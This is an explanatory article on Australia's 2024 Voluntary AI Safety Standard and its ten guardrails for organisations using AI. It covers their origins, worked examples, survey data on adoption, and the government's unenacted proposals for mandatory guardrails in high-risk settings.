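# Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and its ten guardrails

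## Where the standard came from and whom it addresses

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* on 5 September 2024 to guide all Australian organisations in developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) safely. It sets out ten commitments, which the department calls guardrails, on matters such as accountability, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Each guardrail has a set of numbered actions. The standard creates no legal duties, and organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. By December 2026 the department had retired it, with a notice on the page *Why we wrote the standard* that directs readers to newer guidance.

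The standard is voluntary, although the department repeatedly writes that organisations "must" do certain things. These requirements apply only to organisations that choose to adopt the standard, and adopting it in full means adopting all ten guardrails.

### From ethics principles to a standard

The history starts in 2019 with Data61, the data-science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper that the government released for comment, proposed eight principles for ethical AI. The final eight appeared on 7 November 2019 in *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2019). They cover fairness, accountability, human-centred values, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. AI systems should also be safe and reliable, protect privacy and data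 security, and be transparent and explainable. Under the principle of contestability, people can challenge what an AI system does to them. Five of the eight were already in the draft. The other three draft principles, that AI should produce net benefits, do no harm and comply with the law, lost their separate headings.

The principles were voluntary too. Five companies, among them Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, signed up to try them out, as Global Government Forum reported in *Businesses to trial Australian government's AI principles* (2019). But a principle such as fairness describes a property that an AI system should have, without specifying who in a company should check for it, when, or against what measure. Dawson and colleagues had seen the need for something more practical and attached a toolkit to their draft, with impact assessments, risk assessments, regular monitoring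 and ways for people to seek recourse. All of these reappear in the guardrails five years later, and icons in the standard link the actions to the 2019 principles.

On 1 June 2023 the government released a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, asking where existing rules fell short and what further mechanisms might help. The law firm Sidley, in *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), identified a second concern in the paper, that Australian organisations were slow to adopt AI. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the press release that launched the paper, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, spoke of building "trust and public confidence". The idea that people will use AI more once they trust it appears in everything the government published on the subject over the next fifteen months.

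The consultation ran until 4 August 2023. It drew more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from private individuals, and several hundred people attended town halls and roundtables, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. The response came out on 17 January 2024 (OECD, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, 2025).

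The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reports broad agreement among submitters that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. Businesses also found it hard to navigate the "plethora" of AI principles, guidelines and frameworks, and wanted someone to turn principles into actions.

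The government responded to the practical grievance with the voluntary standard. It asked the National AI Centre, its body for supporting AI in industry, to work with business and combine the existing frameworks into a single source. It promised only to consider and consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. Although the consultation had found voluntary commitments inadequate, the government began with a voluntary standard because, it argued, legislation would take longer and businesses could use practical help at once.

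A temporary AI Expert Group worked on mandatory guardrails rather than the voluntary standard. Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, named its twelve members, who came from law, ethics and computer science. They first met on 2 February 2024 and had a term ending on 30 June. Under its terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency quoted in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), the group was to advise on options for mandatory guardrails. Its work went into the proposals paper, a consultation document on those guardrails that was published on the same day as the standard. Husic later said that the group's work "informed" the paper, whereas the ADM+S Centre, which researches automated decision-making and had three of its own academics in the group, wrote in *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) that the group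 "led the development" of it.

The National AI Centre, which sits inside the department, produced the standard. Its acknowledgements credit three partners with extensive contributions: CSIRO's Data61, the Human Technology Institute and the Gradient Institute. The Gradient Institute describes its own part more modestly, as "input", in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* (2024). All three partners had links to the Expert Group through its members: Ed Santow had co-founded the Human Technology Institute, Bill Simpson-Young ran the Gradient Institute, and Bronwyn Fox was CSIRO's chief scientist. That overlap probably helps explain why the voluntary guardrails and the proposed mandatory ones are so similar. The centre also thanks industry and consumer bodies for guidance, including the Tech Council of Australia, the Australian Institute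 of Company Directors and the consumer group Choice. Reviewers of the draft included the competition regulator, the eSafety Commissioner and Standards Australia.

The PDF's cover is dated August 2024, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page for the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) gives 5 September as the publication date. Husic's (2024) press release, *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, announced the standard and the proposals paper together. It presents the standard as guidance for businesses "where their use is high risk", but the department addressed the standard to every organisation in the AI supply chain, at any level of risk.

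### Deployers first

The standard distinguishes between AI developers and deployers. A developer designs, develops, tests and provides AI models or components. A deployer uses an AI system, or supplies one, as part of a product or service for customers or for its own staff. Deployers can be individuals as well as organisations. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The loan applicant, who is affected by the system's decisions, is what the department calls an affected stakeholder. One organisation can hold more than one role, as when a manufacturer builds a safety-monitoring system for its own factory. The department's terminology is not entirely consistent, as its glossary, *Terms and definitions*, defines "AI (technology) producer" in nearly the same way as the standard defines a developer.

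All ten guardrails apply to both developers and deployers. A diagram in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* assigns design, data, training, building and testing to developers, and integration, deployment and monitoring to deployers. But the detailed guidance is mostly for deployers. The department explains that most Australian businesses using AI are deployers, and that it heard while preparing the standard that deployers needed the most help. It left the "more complex" guidance for developers to the next version. The first update, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), widened the audience to include developers.

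In the meantime, the first version reached developers mainly through their customers. Most deployers rely on systems that somebody else built, so the guardrails come with advice on writing the relevant commitments into contracts with suppliers. This is sensible, but it depends on the deployer's bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate terms with a software vendor, while a small shop that subscribes to a multinational's chatbot mostly has to take the terms on offer. The department acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that deployers may not fully know or control the factors that make a system risky.

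### International models

The National AI Centre drew on two existing documents for the standard's content. The first, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records an organisation uses to govern its AI. It sets requirements for the organisation and does not specify how well a particular chatbot or scoring model must perform. The second, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

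The guardrails draw much more on the ISO standard than on the NIST framework. More than sixty of their footnotes cite the ISO standard, while seven cite NIST. For instance, an action on communicating leadership's commitment to responsible AI refers to clause 5.1 of the ISO text. The department says that every requirement comes with such a reference, but some actions have none. The purpose is commercial as much as technical. An Australian company that sells abroad should find that its practices already match what foreign customers and authorities expect, and a foreign company should face no hurdle unique to Australia.

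The department overstated this argument on its web page for the standard, where it told businesses that if they complied with the standard they would "also comply with international laws". Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework is a law, and following them does not meet anyone's legal duties under, say, European legislation. The standard itself, however, warns organisations that they may also have to comply with the laws of other countries.

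### What makes a system risky

The standard treats AI separately from ordinary software because of how AI models are built. In ordinary software, programmers write the logic that governs what the program does. AI developers instead set an objective, choose a dataset and let a learning algorithm produce a model that meets the objective. The resulting model often performs better but is harder to interpret and test. This matters most when someone has to explain a decision or keep the outputs within safe limits.

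The department distinguishes two types of AI system. Narrow AI performs one specific task, such as playing chess, recommending content, helping with medical diagnosis or recognising faces. General-purpose AI, which includes large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, handles a broad range of tasks, including some its developers never intended. The department considers general-purpose systems riskier than narrow ones for the same job because people can use them in so many ways and their capabilities are less predictable. By this reasoning, a company that only needs to sort invoices has a safety reason to prefer a tool that does nothing else.

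An AI system's risk depends on how it is used as well as what type it is. An algorithm that suggests when to reorder stock may at worst delay a delivery, while one that ranks job applicants may unlawfully exclude a whole group of people. To help organisations tell such cases apart, the department lists five attributes with accompanying questions. A "yes" answer indicates higher risk.

| Attribute | Questions, in brief | The department's example |
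|---|---|---|
| Technical architecture | Is the system's working opaque to those who supply or use it? Could its use of generative AI lead to harmful outputs? | Generative AI produces marketing materials related to human resources |
| Purpose | Does the output have a legal or other significant effect on a person? Would harm be hard to contest or put right? | A bank's algorithm decides whether to grant a home loan |
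| Context | Does the system affect people with extra legal protection, such as children? Will it run in a public space? | A large retailer uses facial recognition to identify shoplifters |
| Data | Does the system use personal, sensitive or biometric information? Is the data biased or unrepresentative? | A smaller business uses a chatbot to confirm customers' contact details |
| Level of automation | Does the system operate automatically? Does it make decisions without meaningful human oversight? | Autonomous forklifts move pallets in a warehouse |

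The retailer's cameras show how the attributes combine. The department lists the case under context, since a shop is open to the public and children visit it. But the system also processes faces, which are biometric information, so the answer under data is "yes" as well. Under purpose, much depends on what follows a match, because a false accusation of theft is serious for the person accused and may be hard to undo. Under automation, it matters whether an employee checks the image before anyone acts on it. The department also notes that risk grows when a long time passes between a fault and the responsible team noticing the harm.

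The department does not specify how many "yes" answers make a system high-risk, and its examples range from face scanners to a chatbot that confirms phone numbers. Each organisation has to decide how much weight to give each answer. That is workable in a voluntary guide, but a law has to define which systems it covers, and working out that definition was one of the main tasks of the proposals paper.

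### Existing law and the law to come

Although the standard adds no legal duties, the organisations that use it already have plenty. The department matches common AI failures with the general laws that may apply to them:

- An insecure system can raise questions under privacy law, the law of negligence and directors' duties.
- Misleading output, or a misleading claim about what an AI product can do, may breach the Australian Consumer Law.
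- Output that excludes people or disproportionately affects them on grounds such as age, race, sex or disability may breach anti-discrimination law.

Negligence covers any failure by an organisation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to people to whom it owes a duty of care. Directors must also understand the risks of the AI their organisation uses and the laws that apply to it. The Australian Government's *Essential AI practices*, which replaced the standard, repeats this point and cites section 180 of the Corporations Act as the source of directors' duty of care and diligence.

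One of the department's own cases shows that these laws can bring large penalties without an AI statute. The hotel-comparison site Trivago presented itself as a way to find the cheapest room, but its ranking algorithm also gave significant weight to the fee that each booking site paid, so the top result was often not the cheapest. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers.

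But the court acted only after customers had overpaid. The government had identified this gap in January 2024, concluding that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent" harms from AI before they occur. The guardrails are preventive steps, such as testing a system before release or assessing whom it might hurt, but because the standard is voluntary, they close the gap only for organisations that choose to take them.

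The department gave businesses a further reason to adopt the standard, writing that it "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". It also aligned the first nine guardrails closely with the mandatory ones in the proposals paper. On this reasoning, a company that adopted the standard in 2024 would have done most of the work of complying before any law took effect. Husic went further in his press release, referring to certainty for businesses "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails" and suggesting that only the timing was undecided. The department is more guarded in the disclaimer at the front of the standard, where it states that the publication "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action".

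## What the ten guardrails ask an organisation to do

An organisation that adopts the standard makes ten commitments, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources numbered as follows:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with an owner for AI use, staff training and a strategy for complying with the law.
2. Identify and reduce risks through a risk management process.
3. Protect AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data.
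4. Test models and systems before deployment, and monitor them afterwards.
5. Keep AI systems under meaningful human oversight, so that people can intervene.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI, when it plays a part in decisions and when it generated the content they see.
7. Give the people whom AI affects a way to challenge its use or its results.
8. Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
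9. Keep records that let third parties check compliance with the guardrails.
10. Engage with the people a system may affect, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The department breaks the ten guardrails down into 116 numbered actions. An organisation takes some of these once, such as writing an AI policy, and repeats others for every AI system. The department advises starting with guardrail 1, so that somebody is in charge. For a single system, though, the work has to start with guardrail 10 and the people the system might harm, because nobody can design a test without knowing which harm to test for.

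### From a possible harm to a test

Under guardrail 10, staff record the points where a system affects people: when someone uses it or sees its output, when it processes personal data, and when it makes or influences a decision about someone. They consider whether each of these could harm a person, a group or society, and carry out an impact assessment if it could. They also look for bias, which the department defines as a systematic difference in treatment. Some bias is justified, as when a medical tool accounts for differences between men and women. Bias is "unwanted" when it leaves people worse off, and unlawful when the disadvantage stems from a legally protected attribute, such as race or disability.

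Staff then weigh these harms under guardrail 2. The organisation has to decide beforehand how much risk it will tolerate and which uses it will rule out. The department warns against letting a system's expected benefits obscure its harms. It also wants staff to consider unintended uses and the danger that people will rely too heavily on the output. After adding a safeguard, staff reassess the risk to see whether the safeguard worked.

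Under Guardrail 4, the most technical part of the standard, staff turn each harm into acceptance criteria, measurable conditions the system must meet before it is deployed. Each criterion must relate to at least one identified harm and include the threshold at which the organisation considers that harm under control. If fairness was a concern in the risk assessment, for instance, the criteria need a measure of fairness. Staff record the criteria in an acceptance criteria registry, along with their reasons for choosing them and for thinking them adequate, so that a later reviewer can question the threshold as well as the test result.

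The department illustrates this with ManufaxCo, an invented manufacturer. Its SafeZone system watches factory floors through cameras, warns staff of hazards such as spills, and responds to spoken commands. Four of ManufaxCo's criteria show how a worry becomes a number:

| Possible harm | Acceptance criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SafeZone misses a hazard and someone gets hurt | It detects more than 90% of hazards | Staff act out different types of hazard |
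| False alarms keep stopping work | Fewer than 30% of stoppages are unnecessary | A small pilot runs under full human oversight |
| A blocked camera goes unnoticed | An alarm sounds if something significantly obstructs the view for more than 20 seconds | Testers obstruct cameras or make them fail |
| Voice control works less well for some workers | It handles at least 90% of commands correctly across accents and dialects | Testers try voice control in various working conditions of the machinery |

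These thresholds are looser than they may seem. If 100 hazards arise, a system that only just passes will miss almost ten and raise about 38 false alarms alongside some 90 correct ones. That may be acceptable where SafeZone adds to existing protections, and ManufaxCo requires it to work with them. But the department gives no reasons for the figures, although guardrail 4 calls for explicit justification of every criterion.

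The test plan has to cover all the criteria and include tests of both the model and the system. A model test examines the underlying AI model, for example whether it recognises a spill in a video image. A system test examines the whole product in realistic conditions, for example whether a worker gets the warning in time. The test data should resemble what the system will meet in use, but it must not come from the training data, because a model can do well on examples it was trained on and still fail on new ones. For general-purpose AI, the plan also includes red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour.

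ManufaxCo's tests revealed too many false alarms. The pilot plant differed from the training data in its lighting, camera angles, wall colours and equipment, so the developers obtained new data and tested again. Meanwhile, workers reported that voice control had trouble understanding people from multicultural backgrounds, and the company switched to another vendor's voice model. ManufaxCo had a criterion for accents, so its tests should have caught this problem before workers did, but the department describes no test of that criterion.

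After testing, staff write a report covering the goals and methods, the results of each test case, the causes of any failures, and recommended fixes, including which can wait for a later release. The person accountable for the system then decides whether to deploy it.

Guardrail 5 requires every AI system to have a person with the skills, tools and authority to intervene. It does not prescribe a form of control, such as a stop button or a human check on each decision, so organisations decide what intervention each system needs. Under guardrail 1, leaders stay accountable for AI and cannot outsource that responsibility. The department cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal rejected the argument and held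 Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website.

### After deployment

Under guardrail 4, staff keep checking whether the system meets its acceptance criteria once it is in use. A month after deployment, ManufaxCo found a reliability problem through monitoring and traced it to camera calibration. Later, new machinery and materials introduced hazards that were not in the training data, and SafeZone failed to recognise them. ManufaxCo found out because people reported several near misses. Automatic monitoring would probably not have been enough, because a system cannot log a hazard that it does not detect.

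People outside an organisation can also notice harms that its monitoring misses. Guardrail 4 therefore calls for feedback channels, and guardrail 7 calls for a process that lets people challenge the use of AI, ask for a remedy and receive a response. One accountable person oversees these complaints. The department does not set a deadline for responses or a rule on when an organisation should reverse a decision.

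Organisations also decide whether a system is risky enough to need regular audits. An organisation may decide against any audits if it documents why. The development team should not lead an audit, but the auditors can work for the same organisation. ManufaxCo used another internal technical team, which recommended moving cameras to reduce blind spots.

Under guardrail 9, an organisation collects its documentation in an inventory of AI systems. Each entry lists the accountable people and the system's purpose, limitations, data, risks, acceptance criteria, test results and audit findings.

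### Data, disclosure and suppliers

The remaining guardrails provide the information this process depends on. Under guardrail 3, organisations document where a system's training and test data came from and what rights they have to use it. They also record how they have applied Australia's privacy principles and the Essential Eight, a government cybersecurity model, to each system. Data about First Nations communities has further conditions, including free, prior and informed consent, which a community can withdraw if the organisation departs from the agreed use.

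Guardrail 6 covers disclosure to users. In another of the department's invented examples, a hotel-booking company resembling Trivago realises that customers may assume the top search result is the cheapest, even though hotels can pay to rank higher. It stops advertising the "cheapest" price and adds a prominent notice about its commercial arrangements to every search.

Suppliers hold much of the information that deployers need, and guardrail 8 covers how the two exchange information. Developers should describe a system's capabilities, limitations, known risks, test results, data and known bias. Deployers report back on how they expect to use the system and on any faults, incidents or unwanted bias. The department says deployers "are required to" share their information, but that developers should share as much as possible "while protecting commercially sensitive information". A developer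 could therefore follow the guardrail and still withhold details of data or testing that a deployer needs.

The department's main remedy is its contract advice, which accompanies every guardrail except the first. Under guardrail 4, for example, the parties settle who will monitor the system, and under guardrail 7 they agree on a process for contested outcomes. A voluntary commitment can become binding this way, because a deployer can enforce a contract term. The law firm Allens' *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024) turns the guardrails into questions for businesses and advises deployers to also ask about their suppliers' own suppliers.

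### A purchase that fails the assessment

EcoRetail, an invented chain of 15 stores, considers using facial recognition to deter shoplifters and protect its staff. The vendor's system compares each customer's face with a large database and is 99% accurate. With about 300 visitors a day across all stores, EcoRetail calculates that the system could misidentify three people daily. Its staff then ask whether the system is equally accurate for everyone, and learn that accuracy drops to 95% for particular racial groups. The error rate for those groups is therefore 5%, five times the overall rate.

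A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish false matches, where the system flags an innocent customer, from missed matches, where it fails to recognise a known shoplifter. Suppose three of the 300 visitors are known shoplifters. A system that never flagged anyone would miss all three and still be 99% accurate. An equally accurate system could catch all three and wrongly flag three innocent customers, so half of its alerts would be false. EcoRetail's three daily errors could therefore mean three false accusations or none. EcoRetail would need both error rates for each group to write useful acceptance criteria.

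EcoRetail decides against the system because the vendor cannot explain where its dataset came from or how representative it is, and because signs at the door may not be enough for informed consent. Staff sometimes worry about their safety, but they do not think the benefit justifies the surveillance. A busier chain would have even more reason for caution. EcoRetail's 300 visitors a day amount to only 20 per store, and at 300 per store the same error rate would produce 45 errors a day.

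### The limits of self-assessment

EcoRetail, whose brand depends on diversity and inclusion, judged the camera system against its own tolerance for risk and decided not to buy it. A retailer with a higher tolerance could take the same steps and buy the cameras, and both could truthfully report that they had followed the guardrails. The department suggests industry benchmarks where they exist but sets no minimum thresholds.

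Outsiders are unlikely to spot a weak threshold. Guardrail 9 calls for records that third parties can assess, but no third party is assigned to assess them, and nobody certifies compliance. The government proposed conformity assessments only for the compulsory version. Guardrail 1 includes a commitment to publish the accountability process, but none of its 21 actions mentions publication. Allens still expected some indirect pressure, predicting that regulators, including the privacy, consumer and corporate regulators, would look to the standard when enforcing existing law.

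Small businesses face a further difficulty because the person who proposes an AI system may also be the one who checks it, as in the department's chatbot example. The head of sales at NewCo, which has 50 employees, proposes a customer chatbot to speed up service and support sales growth. She also chooses the supplier, negotiates the contract, tests the system, assesses the risks and decides how to deploy it. This works well in the example, where she finds bias when testing a planned discount and restricts the chatbot to internal use. But with a major product launch approaching, a less careful manager could have approved their own proposal with no one else to object. If a large developer refused to hand over its test results, NewCo could only run its own tests or look for another supplier.

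### What organisations report doing

Most of the evidence on what organisations do in practice comes from surveys by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, with funding from the National AI Centre, which also produced the standard. Managers describe their own organisations in these surveys, and nobody verifies their answers.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) provides a baseline from before the standard. In March and April 2024, the firm used an online panel to survey 413 people with influence over AI strategy at organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. Allens repeated the main finding, that 78% of organisations believed their AI matched Australia's AI Ethics Principles but only 29% had the necessary practices in place.

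The 78% is the average level of agreement with eight statements, one for each principle. The 29% is the average uptake of eight example practices, which ranged from 22% for assessing human rights risks to 37% for safety risk assessments, so it does not mean that 29% of organisations had done everything necessary. The gap also depends on the examples chosen. For privacy, Fifth Quadrant chose the reporting of security vulnerabilities, at 31%, although 43% of organisations gave users information about how they handled personal data. Either way, managers expressed belief in their systems far more often than they reported the practices.

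The firm repeated the survey in April and May 2025, about seven months after the standard came out, with 418 respondents. For Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), it expanded its list of practices from 38 to 45 to match the guardrails. Organisations earn points for practices they have in place and fewer points for those they plan. The average score was 43 out of 100, compared with 44 a year earlier. Individual practices changed little too:

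| Practice in place | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 27% | 25% |
| Impact assessments | 26% | 30% |
| Oversight suited to self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% | 23% |
| Recourse for members of the public whom AI harms | 30% | 30% |
| Assessment of vendors' performance claims | 18% | 21% |

With about 400 respondents each year, changes this small could be due to chance. The results give no evidence that the standard had improved practice by then, though seven months is a short time to set up so many processes. The figure for vendors is the most worrying, because 67% of organisations used third-party systems in 2025. EcoRetail learned about the 95% accuracy rate only because its staff questioned the vendor's claim.

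About a third of respondents told Fifth Quadrant in 2025 that their organisation had the standard in place. Few can have adopted it in full, because even organisations with 1,000 or more employees had an average of only 16 of the 45 practices in place, and those with 20 to 99 employees had 13.

Fifth Quadrant also built an online self-assessment tool, which nearly 250 organisations completed. Their average score was 44, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* takes the match with the 2025 index as a sign that this figure represents the whole country. That inference is weak because these organisations chose to take part and their scores were much more spread out, with 31% in the lowest band against 17% in the index, and 21% in the highest against 12%. Still, the answers suggest which guardrails organisations put off. While 45% had set up an AI risk or governance committee,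 only 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and declining performance in live systems.

The smallest businesses appear only in a separate monthly survey of at least 400 small and medium enterprises. The survey includes firms with fewer than five employees and weights results by industry, location and size, according to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of the businesses surveyed had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. The most common safeguard among those using AI was checking its outputs before they affected customers, which about half did. Far fewer told customers that they used AI or gave them a formal way to raise concerns, practices covered by guardrails 6 and 7.

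## The plan to make the guardrails compulsory for high-risk AI

The voluntary standard lets each organisation decide how much harm to tolerate. On the day it published the standard, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed limiting that freedom for riskier systems, but the government never enacted any of the proposals. The *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) sets out which AI the law should cover, what developers and deployers of that AI would have to do, and what kind of law should require it.

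The plan resembles product safety law, under which makers of medicines and medical devices must meet certain duties before they can sell in Australia. Many existing laws that apply to AI bind only the business that uses a system, even when the company that built it is better placed to fix a fault. The department wanted both to have duties that started before anyone was harmed.

### Which AI would count as high-risk

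A system could fall under the guardrails because of its known or foreseeable use, or because it was a general-purpose AI model. For uses, the department proposed six principles, which organisations would apply to their own systems. One of its examples is a service that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job. The department calls this high-risk because it can affect people's access to work and discriminate against certain groups. It did not rate the service principle by principle, but its explanations suggest an assessment like this:

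| Principle: the risk of harm to | The CV scanner |
|---|---|
| (a) a person's human rights | High. Biased training data can lead it to mark down women, as a hiring program at Amazon did before the company scrapped it |
| (b) a person's physical or mental health or safety | Usually low |
| (c) a person's legal position, or an effect of similar weight | High. The department suggests that online recruitment without human intervention may qualify |
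| (d) groups of people, including cultural groups | High. The same bias affects every applicant from the group |
| (e) the economy, society, environment or rule of law | Low for one employer, higher if many employers use the same scanner |
| (f) the severity and extent of all the above | Depends on the number of applicants, the likelihood of bias and the safeguards |

At the other extreme, a system that fills in payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to be high-risk. An automated rostering system falls in between, since it could keep people from working if it ignored their caring duties. Whether facial recognition is high-risk depends on how it is used. Using it to unlock a phone is not necessarily high-risk, but EcoRetail's cameras would have raised questions about privacy, discrimination and what happens to a customer after a match.

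The department wanted organisations to consider the principles "as a whole", but it set no threshold. Principle (f) is also partly circular, because one suggested consideration is how well existing safeguards work. A company could argue that its scanner is not high-risk because it has tested for bias, and so escape the legal duty to test for bias.

The alternative was a list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill of the time. Both lists include recruitment. A list gives companies more certainty but can cover harmless tools in a sensitive field. The EU therefore exempts some systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The department asked for views on both approaches. It also asked whether Australia should ban some uses, and proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

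General-purpose AI needed a different test because nobody can list all its uses in advance. The department defined a general-purpose model as one "capable of being used, or capable of being adapted for use" for many purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. It argued that once a particular harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent.

The department was inconsistent about which models this covered. It introduced the category as relating "only to advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its definition sets no minimum capability, so it would include a small language model that drafts emails and summarises meetings. The Canadian bill also covered all general-purpose models. The EU sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and adds more for those that pose a "systemic risk". The department invited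 comment on narrower tests, such as one based on a scientific panel's advice or a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

### Nine familiar duties and a new one

The first nine mandatory guardrails have almost the same headings as the voluntary ones, but some ask for more:

- Under guardrail 3, organisations would have to disclose their data sources and keep illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material, out of training data.
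- Under guardrail 4, developers of general-purpose models would have to test them adversarially for dangerous capabilities.
- Under guardrail 6, organisations would have to make their best efforts to ensure that people can detect AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
- Under guardrail 9, organisations would have to hand over records to the authorities on request. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian Government.

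The plan also gave developers their own duties, whereas the voluntary standard affected them mainly through their customers' contracts. For the CV scanner, the software company would test its accuracy for different groups and design it so that a person could intervene. The employer would train the staff who oversee it, tell applicants about it and handle their complaints. An employer that changed the model enough could become a developer, and the department asked how much change that should require.

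The two lists differ at guardrail 10, which in the voluntary standard is engagement with the people a system may affect. The mandatory version would instead require a conformity assessment, a check that the organisation has met the other guardrails. The developer would have to complete this before putting a high-risk system on the market and repeat it periodically. A new assessment would also be required if a deployer retrained the system or changed it in a way that significantly affected compliance. An organisation that passed would receive a certificate it could show to the public.

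The department left open whether the developer, a third party, or a government body or regulator would carry out the check. The answer might change as more qualified assessors became available. A developer that assessed itself would still be judging its own thresholds, as under the voluntary standard, although a regulator could now demand the records behind its judgement.

The compulsory version had no separate guardrail for stakeholder engagement, though the department called engagement critical and expected it to inform risk management. The Human Technology Institute, which had helped to write the voluntary standard, wanted to restore it. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), proposed a duty to consult stakeholders and another to plan how to shut a high-risk system down safely at the end of its life.

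The two lists were so similar that they caused some confusion. Daswin De Silva, an AI researcher at La Trobe University, complained that it would take an expert to work out the differences. His comment appeared in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, which collected comments from the day of the announcement and the day after.

### Three ways to legislate

The department described three legal routes and asked which would work best.

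The most incremental option was to amend existing laws sector by sector, with each government agency reviewing its own laws and adding the guardrails they lacked. Businesses already know these laws and their regulators, a company that works in one sector would face less duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might define high-risk AI differently, or delay the work for lack of money or expertise. They could impose duties before a product's release only where their laws already allowed it, as with medicines. The department expected this option to be slow and to raise costs for companies that work across several sectors.

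Under a framework law, parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once. The definitions would have no force until other laws referred to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. This would give every sector the same definitions and leave fewer loopholes. But the framework would apply only through the laws that referred to it, so it might still not cover developers, and many agencies would have to change their laws at about the same time.

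A single AI Act would impose the duties directly. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them where other laws left gaps. Sectors with equivalent rules, such as medical devices, could be exempt. The Act would cover developers, apply one definition across the economy and fit more easily with European and Canadian rules. Its drawbacks would be possible duplication, the need to coordinate regulators, and the time and money needed to set it up.

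Under either of the first two routes, an employer that used the CV scanner might face new duties through employment or discrimination law, while the company that sold it might face none. An Act would bind both. The department did not name a preferred route, but its analysis leans towards an Act. It listed duplication and coordination as problems with an Act "unless mitigated through good legislative design", and it admitted that the other routes might not reach developers. That gap matters most for general-purpose models, because their developers control much of the risk, so anyone who wanted guardrails on all such models had a strong reason to want an Act.

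### How the proposals were received

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, after four weeks. It received more than 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, told Scimex that such a short period put civil society at a disadvantage against well-funded technology companies.

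Early reactions were mostly favourable. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor who sat on the government's AI Expert Group, said in a statement from the ADM+S Centre that Australia had to use AI responsibly to benefit fully from it. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia called the government's paper "thoughtfully prepared". Thirteen academics (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) agreed with the government that existing laws and enforcement were not fit for purpose.

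Survey evidence supported the argument that regulation would build trust. Nicole Gillespie, who studies trust at the University of Queensland, told Scimex that in her 2023 survey 70% of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary, and only a third considered current safeguards sufficient. About three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its operator had assurance measures, such as accuracy monitoring. However, these responses describe attitudes and do not establish that people would use AI more once a law was in force.

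The Human Technology Institute's support was conditional. It took no position on whether Australia had the right overall mix of general and AI-specific laws, but said that if the government went ahead, either a framework law or an AI Act would be suitable if carefully drafted. It also proposed many of the enforcement details that the department had left for later. Whoever was responsible for a decision made with AI would be presumed legally liable for its effects unless they could show otherwise, and people who already had a legal claim could add a breach of the guardrails to it. In return, organisations that complied in good faith would face less liability and have an advantage in government procurement.

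The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) became less supportive of the plan within a month. On 5 September, the AIIA (2024) welcomed a "clear definition of high-risk settings" and urged the government to have the guardrails in place before the next election. By 4 October, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), it called the principles for defining those settings "too ambiguous" and warned against rushing into legislation. It rejected an AI Act as too heavy-handed and preferred a narrow version of the framework option, with most of the detail left to technical standards.

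The AIIA reasonably asked whether the definition of high-risk AI required harm under only one principle or under several, which companies need to know. But its proposal to regulate only where there is a "clear and imminent threat of harm" would leave out much of what the plan was meant to cover. A biased CV scanner may keep thousands of people out of work over several years without posing an imminent threat to anyone. The test also does not fit the association's own examples of high-risk AI, which include social scoring to deny people services.

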